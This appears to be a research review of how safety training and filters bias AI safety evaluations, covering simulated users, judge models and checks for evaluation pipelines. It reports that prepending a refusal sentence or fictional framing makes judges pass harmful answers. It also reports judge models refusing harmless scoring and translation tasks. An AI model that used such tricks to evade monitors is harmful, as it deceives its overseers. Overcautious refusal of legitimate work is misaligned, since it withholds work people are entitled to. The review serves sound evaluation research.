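- In *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), researchers trained models on the messages of individual people and asked judge models to tell the real messages from the simulated ones. With a finished model as the starting point, the judges did little better than chance. With the base version of the same model, GPT-5.5 mistook the simulated message for the real one only 36.3% of the time. This test covered two people.

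Even a clear result would not show that safety training was the cause, because the finished models have also had other training that the base models have not.

Jun and colleagues came closest to separating the training stages. They compared role-play after a model had learned to follow instructions with role-play after it had also been through preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The gap in scores between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.53 points to 7.63. It widened most in the scores for fidelity to the character, which rose from 15.88 to 16.67 for moral characters but fell from 13.44 to 7.01 for immoral ones.

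So something in preference training made portrayals of immoral characters less faithful. The cause could be safety, since preference training often rewards harmless answers, but it often also rewards helpfulness and a pleasant tone. Comparing a safety-trained simulator with a helpful-only version of the same model would better isolate the effect of safety training, but no published study appears to have done this.

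Removing refusals from a finished model is a poor substitute. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) examined models edited to remove the internal direction associated with refusing. On decisions where the original models had never refused, the edited models differed in other ways, including how optimistic they were. If an edited model played a villain better, the evaluator could not be sure that the missing refusals were the reason.

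General assistant training is the more likely reason that simulated customers are polite and cooperative. An endpoint with relaxed filters therefore probably won't produce a convincing angry customer. A helpful-only model could have the same fault, because its developers also trained it as an assistant. For dishonest or cruel characters, safety training may well add to the problem, but nobody has measured how much.

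### Simulated users who are worse than real ones

Simulators can also make people nastier than they are. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, simulated 1,186 real users of X who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election. Six models replied to the same posts the real users had answered. In one condition, a model received only a score for the user's political leaning, and in the other it received the user's name, biography and 30 past posts.

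The models wrote few toxic replies when given only a user's political leaning. They wrote more when given the user's past posts, and the two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, exceeded the real users' rate of about 5%. A reply counted as toxic if an automatic classifier scored it above 0.6 out of 1.

They also compared each reply with the 30 posts in its prompt by calculating the share of those posts that were no more toxic than the reply. If a model reproduced a user's normal range, this share would average about 50%, and only about one reply in 31 would be more toxic than all 30 posts. Most models were above 50%. The Google models had a sharp peak at 100%, so many of their replies were at least as toxic as the most toxic post in the prompt.

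The models exaggerated more than toxicity. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users matched the user's politics 45% of the time with the label alone and 95% with past posts. Its replies for politically neutral users stayed neutral 71% of the time without past posts, but only 13% with them. With past posts, the rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in its replies as in real replies. Nudo and colleagues conclude that the models turn a person's most noticeable traits into a caricature.

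These are older models writing single short replies about politics, so the figures may not apply to current simulators in long conversations, but other studies have found similar distortions. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) found a stronger negative correlation between agreeableness and toxicity among simulated users (−0.32) than among real ones (−0.18). Jeong and colleagues' strongest intervention made simulated maths students express doubt in 57.2% of their messages, compared with 33.7% for real students.

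The same simulation can make some posts too toxic and others not toxic enough. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) recreated a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. The simulated opening posts had an average toxicity of 0.116, compared with 0.031 for the real ones, but the simulated comments were less toxic than real comments.

The amount of detail in the prompt may therefore affect whether the simulated user is too mild or too hostile. A short label such as "angry customer" may produce someone too mild, while a page of the customer's worst messages may produce someone more abusive than any real customer. A target that stops responding calmly to the more abusive customer has a real weakness, but its failure rate in the test would overstate how often it fails with the public.

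These results are also evidence that safety training does not always prevent hostile output. Nudo and colleagues suggest that examples of a user's own language weaken the model's usual restraint. Evaluators can use such examples to get harsher messages, but should compare those messages with the whole range of real ones, not just the most extreme ones.

### Delusions and suicidal thoughts

Evaluators cannot ethically recruit people in a crisis and assign them to a chatbot that may make things worse, so they have a strong reason to simulate these users. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used 4,200 conversations with six chatbots to test whether chatbots still respond safely to distress when it is mixed with delusional beliefs.

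The researchers started with 40 reports of real people whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced. Claude Opus 4.6 combined features of these cases into 30 fictional people, and a co-author with clinical training reviewed them. Each person believed an AI was conscious or godlike, depended emotionally on one, or had a spiritual mission. Qwen3.6-27B then played these people for 16 turns.

To keep the model in character as the distressed person, the researchers swapped the role labels in its conversation history. A chat model always writes the assistant's next message, so the program labelled the simulated person's messages as the assistant's and the chatbot's messages as the user's.

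They also divided each conversation into phases and gave the model new instructions for each one. The simulated person began with casual conversation, then expressed mild distress, then had trouble functioning, for example because of insomnia. In the last four turns, the person spoke of self-harm, suicide or hurting someone else. New instructions at each phase probably reduce the drift that *Persistent Personas?* found in long conversations, since the model does not have to rely on a description it received 15 turns earlier.

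Every simulated person appeared in two versions, one with the delusion and one with the same distress but no delusion. Three of the six chatbots responded very differently to the two versions. OLMo-3-7B directed the person to some form of help during the final phase in 66% of conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 instead tended to intervene more when there was a delusion.

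Two people with clinical psychology training checked a sample of the simulated messages. Their ratings of distress agreed well with the level the researchers had intended (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement on whether a message contained a delusion was lower, at 0.57. Some messages may not have expressed the intended delusion clearly, or delusional ideas may have appeared in messages meant to have none. Either error would make the versions with and without delusions more alike, so the true effect of delusions could be larger than the study found.

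This check shows that the messages largely contained what the prompt asked for, but the researchers did not compare them with real chat logs, so it does not show that people in distress write like this. They call the messages "stylised" and acknowledge that real distress can rise and fall in ways their fixed phases do not capture. The simulated conversations are also much shorter than the prolonged use described in published cases.

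If the simulator softened its messages, a chatbot would appear less likely to confirm delusions, because a vaguer delusion gives it less to agree with. But the chatbot could also appear worse at directing people to help. A simulated user who only hints at self-harm may not prompt a referral, and the score would count that as a failure to intervene in a crisis.

Researchers could compare the simulated conversations with real ones, because others have already analysed chat logs from people with delusions. The comparison could show, for example, whether real users state suicidal thoughts as plainly as the simulated ones do in their last four turns, or mention them once in passing and change the subject.

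## Scoring transcripts with a judge model

A simulated conversation becomes a measurement only when a judge model scores it. The judge has to read everything the target wrote, including text that a safety-trained model would refuse to write. As a result, the judge can fail to return a score or return a biased one. Researchers can compare a judge's scores with a person's, so there is more evidence on judges than on the other instrument models.

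### Judges that return no score

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, an October 2026 report from Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, gives the clearest account of missing scores. It compares the laboratory's small Brazilian Portuguese model with other models on MT-Bench-PT, a test with nine categories of question. A Claude model graded each answer from 1 to 10. On two of the six safety questions, the judge refused to score any of the six models, regardless of their answers.

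Each refused call came back as a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", and the program averaged the scores it had, so the safety score covered four questions instead of six. The researchers searched their older results and found the same refusals in eight reports, none of which mentioned that two questions were never scored.

The judge refused the same two questions for every model, so the remaining scores still compare the models on equal terms, but they leave out how the models did on those two questions. The final Manacá model averaged 9.00 on the four scored questions, and its strongest rival, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. If the missing answers could have scored anything from 1 to 10, the average over all six questions is between 6.33 and 9.33 for Manacá and between 6.83 and 9.83 for Tucano2-qwen, and these ranges overlap almost completely.

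The researchers also ran a larger safety test without a judge model, using a simple rule to recognise refusals. Manacá refused 97.2% of 218 requests and Tucano2-qwen 70.6%, the reverse of the judge's ranking. The larger test counts refusals while the judge grades the quality of answers, but the judge's four questions were too few to rank the models anyway. When the researchers read the six Manacá responses that the rule had not counted as refusals, they found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure.

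They made an inexpensive change to the reporting program, which now prints the number of scored items next to each average and counts the judge's refusals for each model. They could not afford a second judge from another developer, so they don't know whether a different model would have scored the two questions.

### Recording a missing score

DataRobot, which sells software for building AI agents, has a benchmark called *safety_refusal* in which an agent receives harmful requests and a judge labels each response safe (1) or unsafe (0). The company's content filter sometimes blocks the judge's prompt because it contains the harmful request. The documentation calls this "a judge-side failure, not an agent failure", and the program marks the result as inconclusive.

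Without that rule, a default score of 0 would have counted the agent as unsafe, though in most safety evaluations a 0 counts as safe. Inconclusive items are still missing data, so their number should be reported next to the score.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a range of models on 20 moral dilemmas. Some providers refused two of them, both about veterinary medicine. The study logged each refusal without scoring it and removed both dilemmas from the main comparison for every model. This keeps the comparison fair but narrows it to the 18 dilemmas that no provider refused.

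The same study gives a reason to treat missing scores and biased scores separately. The models that refused most often had small biases, and the largest biases occurred in models that refused less than 1% of the time. The study measured bias in answers to moral questions rather than in harm scores, but its results show that a judge can return a score every time and still be inaccurate.

Researchers commonly drop refused items, and sometimes describe this as a way to prevent bias. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models edited human-written texts and refused some that contained hate speech. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to find the refusals and removed them all, so that refusal messages would not count as edited texts. The remaining sample had less hate speech than the original, so the results may not hold for the kind of text that the models refused.

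### Harmless tasks with harmful text

Scoring a transcript is a harmless task, even if the transcript is harmful. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested how models handle this combination. They had an uncensored model write harmful texts, kept 1,357 of them, and asked nine models to perform nine ordinary tasks on each, including translation, summary and explanation.

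Many of the models often produced harmful output. When asked for a translation, the models did so for 51.2% of the texts on average. Qwen3 produced harmful output on an average of 3.9 of the nine tasks per text, while Llama 3 did so on only 0.18.

This is indirect evidence about judges. Chu and colleagues counted harmful outputs, so a harmless summary and a refusal look the same in their figures. They also did not test labelling or scoring. A judge may have less reason to refuse than a translator, because it can return a number without repeating the text.

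Chu and colleagues also found that harmful output fell substantially when the prompt told the model to carry out a safety check. A judge prompt is largely an instruction to check for harm, so it might make a refusal more likely, though nobody seems to have tested this. Chu and colleagues also consider it an ethical failure for a model to carry on with a task that involves harmful material, and they point to the code of ethics for professional translators, which requires them to turn down dangerous material. A model trained to that standard would probably be a worse judge.

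In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), models refused 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries for content or ethical reasons, although courts need these translations and summaries. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to change the names and places in queries about violence and other serious harms, not to answer them. It refused several times, so the researchers wrote the new versions by hand.

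Judge models' refusal rates range from almost zero to 100%. In the AfriGuard tests, GPT-5.6 Sol returned nearly every verdict, while Claude Fable 5 failed on most unsafe prompts. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied how heavily Gemini and ChatGPT moderate their answers to 100 sensitive statements. They tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the judges, but it blocked every attempt, citing safety reasons. The same model had responded to all 100 statements when it was the one being tested.

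*A Coin Flip for Safety* left proprietary models out of its study partly because submitting harmful queries for judgement often led to account suspensions. Researchers also tend to drop judges that refuse, before measuring their accuracy, as Lipphardt and colleagues and Slater and colleagues did. Most of the evidence on skewed scores therefore comes from models that did not refuse.

### Moderation bias

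A judge that does return a verdict may favour refusals more than people do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, calls this *moderation bias*. He had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of answers that people had already compared on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers to the same prompt or declare a tie.

A classifier sorted the answers by type. In an *ethical refusal*, the model declines because the request is harmful or inappropriate. In a *technical refusal*, it declines because it lacks an ability, such as access to current news. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons when users judged them, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama 3 did.

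Those figures exaggerate the difference, because the two judges declared fewer ties, which raised the win rates of all kinds of answer. Leaving out the ties gives a fairer comparison:

| Type of answer | Wins with users | Wins with GPT-4o | Wins with Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

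The judges and the users nearly agree on ordinary answers and technical refusals, but the judges favor ethical refusals more than twice as often as the users do. Even with the judges, ethical refusals lose most of the time.

Pasch also ran a regression that controls for the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt and whether the other model refused too. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 12 when GPT-4o did and 23 when Llama 3 did. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama 3. GPT-4o was more lenient than users only on ethical refusals, and Llama 3 was harsher than users on technical ones.

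That pattern fits Pasch's explanation that developers train models to favour safe behaviour, and the models then reward it when judging other models. The pattern also counts against a general preference for short or cautious answers, which should have helped technical refusals too. But Pasch did not compare judges with different training, and he says the study does not identify the cause.

It also doesn't show that the judges were wrong. A person who asks for something harmful will probably vote against the model that refuses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users with malicious intentions reacted more negatively to justified refusals than users with innocent ones did to unjustified refusals. User votes measure satisfaction, so a judge model that disagrees with them could be better at assessing safety. Pasch deliberately takes no position on this.

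The bias matters most in tests of helpfulness and of over-refusal (declining harmless requests). If the judge gives refusals credit for citing an ethical reason, an overcautious target will score higher than it should. In a test of harmful output, a full refusal is normally the right result, so a judge's bias toward refusals distorts the score only if it misclassifies another kind of response as a refusal.

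### Apologies in front of harmful answers

Judge models can rate a harmful answer as safer because it opens with a refusal. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges from five model families on answers about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content, including child sexual abuse material. The study added the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of an answer and changed nothing else. The harmful content was still there, so the judge should have rated both versions equally safe.

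In the first test, each judge compared the safety of an answer with that of an apologetic version of the same answer. The score is the percentage of comparisons won by the apologetic version minus the percentage won by the original, so a judge with no preference scores 0. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, GPT-4o 83, Claude 3 Haiku 67 and Llama 3 70B 66. Command R Plus scored −2, and the smaller Command R scored −49, which means it chose the original more often. Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Command R models.

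This test exaggerates the practical effect, because the apology is the only difference between the two answers. In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers then added the apology to all of one model's answers. The largest increase in that model's win rate was 15 points, with GPT-4 Turbo, while with Command R the rate fell by 8 points. A 15-point shift could still reverse a close ranking.

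Checking a judge against human labels may not reveal this weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if 80% of the safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels by recognising apologies. In their study, the judges that agreed most with people were not consistently the most robust.

### The June 2026 audit of jailbreak judges

In attack testing, the judge usually decides whether a single response is harmful, rather than comparing two answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 responses that three people had labelled. One judge was a dedicated classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The other three were small general-purpose models given a short instruction to answer yes or no.

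*Recall* (sensitivity) is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches. *Precision* is the share of its harmful verdicts that people agree with. Gao's figures imply that people considered about 270 of the responses (45%) harmful. From this we can work out the attack success rate each judge would have reported. The last column gives the share of correct harmful verdicts that changed to harmless when Gao put a refusal sentence in front of the response.

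| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate | Verdicts changed by a refusal sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% | 88% |

The same 596 responses could therefore produce an attack success rate of 3% or 53%. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This lowers the classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure, but leaves Qwen2.5-7B at 8% because that judge's main error is missing harmful responses.

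These results probably do not apply to the much larger models that most evaluators would now choose. Gao did not tune the judges' instructions, so their wording may explain part of the low recall. The figures for changed verdicts are based on 47 responses for Qwen2.5-7B and 16 for Qwen2.5-3B, because those judges had initially caught so few harmful responses.

Real targets also produce mixed responses on their own. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a Telugu prompt that asked how to run a deepfake advertising campaign using a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model gave a step-by-step procedure and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge model rated the answer acceptable because of that section.

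### Recognising refusals

Some evaluations ask the judge only whether the target refused. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) tested whether models can judge this for responses from their own family. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled almost all of their own family's responses to harmful requests as refusals, but ChatGPT-5, the reference judge, disagreed about some of them. Qwen3 also reported a perfect or nearly perfect refusal rate that ChatGPT-5 did not confirm.

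An evaluator who used one of these models to judge models from its own family would overestimate how often they refuse. This doesn't clearly show that the judges favoured their relatives, because all the requests were harmful, and a judge that assumed a refusal from the request alone would make the same error. When researchers had edited a model to remove its refusals, several judges made the opposite error and counted too few refusals.

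The reference was also a model, ChatGPT-5. Two people labelled 20 systems' responses to 10 prompts, and ChatGPT-5's refusal counts correlated with theirs at about 0.98. This is good evidence for using it as a reference, but 10 prompts is a small sample.

Better judge models seem to handle plain refusals well. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), GPT-5.5 sorted refusals by type, using written rules and 25 examples from human coders. Its agreement with people on 100 test cases was moderate to high. In the study of criminal courts, three models from different developers agreed almost perfectly on whether a response was a refusal (0.98 out of 1). They agreed less on whether a response contained a disclaimer (0.75 to 0.80).

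The court researchers also tried to score sanitisation, where a model does the task but cleans up the content. They dropped the measure because their judges could not score it consistently. This is a problem for finding softened outputs automatically, because sanitisation is the same kind of change. A judge that reliably detects a missing attack may still overlook one that is too mild.

### Safety training or surface reading?

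A judge that accepts an apology as proof of safety could have learned to do so from safety training. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, often with an apology, so the training data contains many safe answers that include one. The gap Pasch found between ethical and technical refusals also suggests that safety training is the cause.

However, several results suggest that other harmless text around the harmful part can also change these judges' verdicts. Gao tried three other additions that contain no refusal. One, small talk that reminded the reader to drink water and recycle, changed 18% of Phi-3.5-mini's correct verdicts, 47% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 69% of Qwen2.5-3B's. Presenting the harmful text as dialogue from a novel changed 41% of Phi-3.5-mini's verdicts, slightly more than the refusal sentence did.

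People occasionally made the same mistake. Gao had two annotators check 80 responses whose verdicts had changed, and all 80 were still harmful. In two cases, the refusal sentence had misled one of the annotators. The mistake is easy to make because the question is whether the response complies with the request, and a sentence saying it does not is relevant evidence until the reader sees what follows.

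The judgements in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study are also hard to explain simply. Command R and Command R Plus come from the same company, but apologies counted strongly against an answer with one and made no difference with the other. In the realistic test, the order of the two answers had more effect than the apology, shifting win rates by up to 29 points, and a preference for the second answer has no obvious connection with safety.

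The low recall that Gao reported could also come from a bias towards answering "No". The judges answered with a single word, and "No" meant that the response was harmless, but it is also a natural way to refuse. A model whose training made it reluctant to say "Yes" to harmful material might answer "No" without assessing the response. Gao did not test this, but an evaluator could by reversing the question, so that "Yes" means harmless, and checking whether the answers reverse too.

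A model can learn to ignore the refusal sentence. The sentence changed only about one of the 263 correct harmful verdicts from the HarmBench classifier, a version of Llama 2 trained specifically to label responses. If the main problem is that judges react to surface wording, training or instructing them for the judging task should help more than removing their own refusals. Switching off a content filter would make no difference, because these judges did return a verdict.

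Refusal wording misled many judges in these studies, and safety training is a plausible contributor. None of the studies tested this directly by giving the same transcripts to two versions of one model, with and without safety training, and comparing both sets of scores with human labels.

### Judges that see too much harm

Many judges report too many harmful responses, so safety training does not always make judges lenient. The HarmBench classifier in Gao's audit wrongly flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless responses and missed only 7 of the 270 harmful ones. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge had a recall of 0.977 against human labels but a precision of only 0.528, so nearly half of its positive verdicts were wrong.

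Over-flagging can also come from reacting to particular words rather than the meaning of a sentence. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, compared how seven systems classify hate speech and found that the verdict depends heavily on the system. Some of the 1.3 million test sentences used a slur in a positive statement. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated these as harmful regardless of context, while other systems gave more weight to the whole sentence's meaning.

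A judge can pass a harmful answer because the answer opens with an apology, and flag a friendly sentence because it contains a slur. In both cases the judge relies on a few words that usually go with the right verdict. Whether a safety-trained judge is too lenient or too strict depends on which words the transcripts contain, so an evaluator can't assume either.

Human labels can be biased too. In the same jailbreak study, two annotators disagreed 28 times about whether a response was a refusal or a harmless form of compliance. In 27 of those cases, the annotator who had registered the study's prediction called it a refusal. The researchers settled the disagreements afterwards, but the pattern shows why labellers should not know what result to expect.

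### Disagreement by type of harm

Judges also disagree about what counts as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six judges assess GPT-4o mini's responses to two groups of queries. The first group had 300 queries on automated decisions about people and on advice in regulated fields such as finance. The second had 56 queries on violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. When judges rated whether English responses were safe, alpha was 0.60 for the violence group and −0.04 for the regulated group. The judges' verdicts matched 74% of the time in the regulated group, but only because most judges called nearly everything safe. Agreement was just as poor in the other five languages.

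Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the regulated advice unsafe and explained that a language model should not give such advice. GPT-4o mini, which had written the responses, gave every response the same safety verdict in all six languages. That verdict was presumably "safe", since Haiku was the only judge to call most of the responses unsafe.

The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right. Haiku may have applied a rule from its safety training, and this is one of the more plausible cases of a trained policy shifting a score. But the judges had only a brief definition of safety. Telling them whether unlicensed financial advice counts as unsafe would probably settle many of these disagreements, whatever caused them.

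Other inconsistencies seemed unrelated to refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the Hindi version of a response unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked the same warning. The researchers' reading of a sample suggests that this judge detected appropriate content more reliably than missing content.

The better agreement on violence may also be less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o mini had mostly answered those queries with refusals or standard disclaimers, and recognising a refusal is the easy part of judging. Agreement on whether the response was a refusal reached 0.90 in that group. The result is weak evidence of how well the judges would agree on detailed violent content.

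### How much accuracy depends on the transcripts

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the strongest evidence that judges make large errors for reasons other than refusal wording. The judges it tests include the HarmBench classifier from Gao's audit, which was about 90% accurate on the benchmark's own validation set. On harmful requests sent without an attack technique, the classifier's accuracy was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% for Gemma 27B's. Guessing would give 50%, because the researchers used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

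Part of this drop occurred because the set contained only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, so it had few of the plain refusals that are easy to score.

The errors were also more than a general tendency to be too strict or too lenient, which an evaluator could correct by changing the threshold for a harmful verdict. The researchers tested this with another classifier, JailJudge, on Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated the chance that JailJudge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which does not depend on any threshold. That chance was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack, so changing the threshold could not have fixed JailJudge's errors.

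That study shows that a judge can perform close to chance without ever refusing. Because all its judges were specialised safety models rather than general-purpose assistants, the results do not measure how much error trained refusals add.

The judge's prompt also affects the scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), as summarised in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the only judge for 400 harmful behaviours and found that changing its prompt shifted the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. That is larger than the biggest effect of an apology in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's realistic test, although the two studies measured different things.

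Newer judge models still disagree. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, five current models judged the same 6,840 attack attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% of them harmful, Qwen3.8 Max 66.0%, Grok 4.6 59.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%. A low figure like Gemini's could come from lenient verdicts, or from blocked calls if a program counts them as "not harmful", and a reader can't tell which from the percentage alone.

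### Panels of judges

Combining several judges can reduce these errors if their biases differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels that decided by majority vote. The best panel had only three members, chosen because they agreed well with people, were less swayed by surface features or had opposite biases. It was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected its decisions.

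A panel of judges helps less when its members make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously about a type of harmful request but still disagreed with the human labels. When all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time. Lipphardt and colleagues saw a similar pattern when GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared chatbot responses. In all four comparisons, the two models agreed more with each other than either did with people. The human labels in this study came from two of its researchers working together, so they are an imperfect standard too.

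The voting rule can also give one judge more influence than the evaluator intended. The red-team study counts an attack as successful only if at least four of its five judges label the response harmful. Gemini labelled only 20% of the attempts harmful, so each of the other 80% could count as successful only if all four remaining judges labelled it harmful.

A refusal has the same effect as a lenient verdict if the program counts it as a vote for "not harmful". If the program drops the refusing judge instead, the evaluator has to decide whether all four remaining judges must vote "harmful" or only three. The evaluator should decide this before the run, because refusals will probably be concentrated in the most harmful transcripts, and the decision could change the attack success rate.

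## Checking a pipeline for filter effects

An evaluator can look for filter effects with six checks, listed roughly in order of increasing effort. No single check finds every kind. The worked example is Bloom, because Gupta and colleagues validated it with versions of several of these checks.

### 1. Log refusals and errors

For each planned item, the log should record the stage, the model's role, the category and severity the evaluator asked for, and what came back. Owiredu-Ashley's logs for ADVERSA are a useful example, with the attacker's message, the target's reply, every judge's score and reasons, and a flag for rounds in which a judge scored its own reply. An evaluator should also log the stop reason and the name of the model that answered.

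If an evaluator sets Inspect to fail on refusals, the error message names the model, its role and the policy category, according to UK AISI. When a fallback model answers instead, Anthropic's service does not report why the first model refused. A pilot run without fallbacks therefore shows more clearly what triggers refusals.

A count of refused calls can exaggerate the problem. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or reword a blocked turn, because refusals will continue if it stays in the conversation. One blocked message from a simulated user could therefore cause several refusals, so the log should also record the number of conversations affected.

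Refusals in plain text aren't flagged by a stop reason, so the evaluator has to search for them. Meridian Labs' *Examples* shows two ways to do this. In one, a model reads the transcript and assigns one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) or persistent refusal. The other is a keyword search for phrases such as "I can't", which costs far less but gives more false alarms. Meridian Labs suggests running the keyword search first and passing the hits to the model, though this misses refusals phrased differently. Both examples look for refusals by the assistant, which is usually the target. To find refusals by a simulated user, the evaluator has to search the messages labelled as the user's.

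Missing scores can also have causes other than refusals. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a program may record a judge's refusal as a formatting error, but a formatting error can also be mistaken for a refusal. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, Qwen3.8-27B was missing 54 of the 8,400 scores expected from each judge. The paper attributes the gaps to trouble parsing the responses, but they clustered in particular judges and measures, so they could bias a result just as refusals can.

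Logging finds hard refusals, but not softened outputs or omitted categories.

### 2. Compare the plan with what the pipeline produced

Before generating anything, the evaluator should write down how many tests each category and severity level needs. Afterwards, someone who has not seen the requested labels can sort the finished tests by category and severity, and the evaluator can compare the counts with the plan. This finds missing and softened tests, but it can't find a missing category that the plan also left out.

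For example, Gupta and colleagues had Bloom generate political questions, then sorted them into requests for opinions, policy questions and cultural questions. They tried several generators and settings, and none produced many cultural questions. Comparing the generators would not have revealed this gap, because they all had it.

The plan should also record what the evaluator removed. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) started with Petri's 181 seed instructions, each of which describes one test, and used 149 in their main experiments. They list the excluded seeds by number, so readers can look up which tests are missing. They excluded four of these seeds because the judge or the *auditor*, the instrument model that runs a Petri conversation, sometimes refused.

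Refusals later in the pipeline do more damage. In one comparison of four methods on 50 seeds, the judge Claude Opus 5 refused some transcripts from one method. When a judge refused a seed under one method, the researchers dropped that seed for all four methods, which left only 42 seeds for one of the measures.

### 3. Run the pipeline on a target known to show the behaviour

If an evaluation finds nothing wrong with a target that definitely misbehaves, the evaluation is at fault. Gupta and colleagues wrote system prompts that gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 one of ten odd traits, such as flattery, concern for the moral worth of objects, or growing steadily more cheerful. They hid these prompts from the models that ran and judged the conversations. For each trait, they generated 50 rollouts from the model with the prompt and 50 without it, and repeated this three times.

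Bloom clearly separated the two versions on nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the prompted one, so there was no difference for Bloom to detect.

This is good evidence that Bloom can bring out and recognise a trait, but weak evidence that filters do not affect its results. The instrument models had little reason to refuse work on most of these traits. Even a large bias can also leave prompted and ordinary models far apart. If a pipeline missed half of all failures, a prompted model with a true failure rate of 80% and an ordinary one with 10% would score 40% and 5%.

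To detect a bias like that, the evaluator needs to know how often the misbehaving target misbehaves. For "contextual optimism", one of the Bloom traits, the meta-judge reported that only 24% of the prompted model's rollouts scored between 7 and 9. Either the prompt was weak or Bloom missed cases, and that figure alone doesn't show which. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gives three criteria for models built to misbehave: they should show the behaviour reliably, stay as capable as the original, and write natural outputs. An evaluator can test whether the model shows the behaviour reliably with handwritten prompts before using any instrument model.

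A cheaper option is to try draft scenarios on an older model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) suggests models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If even that model behaves well, the scenario may not offer enough temptation. However, nobody knows the model's true failure rate on a new scenario.

To check for softening, the evaluator can use a target that reacts only to severe messages. For the shop's support assistant, the evaluator could instruct the target to include a code word whenever a customer swears. Suppose the plan calls for 100 customers who swear, but the code word appears in only 35 conversations. If the target follows the instruction reliably, the simulated customer did not swear in the other 65. Ordinary code can count the word, so the result doesn't depend on a judge.

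### 4. Give the judge transcripts with known answers

This check needs a calibration set that both people and the judge have scored. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and tried 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers had refined their instructions while watching these two models fail, which probably helped both.

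Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores. A judge that scored every transcript two points lower than people did would still correlate perfectly with them, but it would score an 8 as a 6, below the 7 that Bloom needs to count the behaviour as present. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with people best at the two ends of the scale, and its few large disagreements showed no pattern. But the check used only three or four transcripts per behaviour, too few to detect a judge that was too lenient on a single behaviour.

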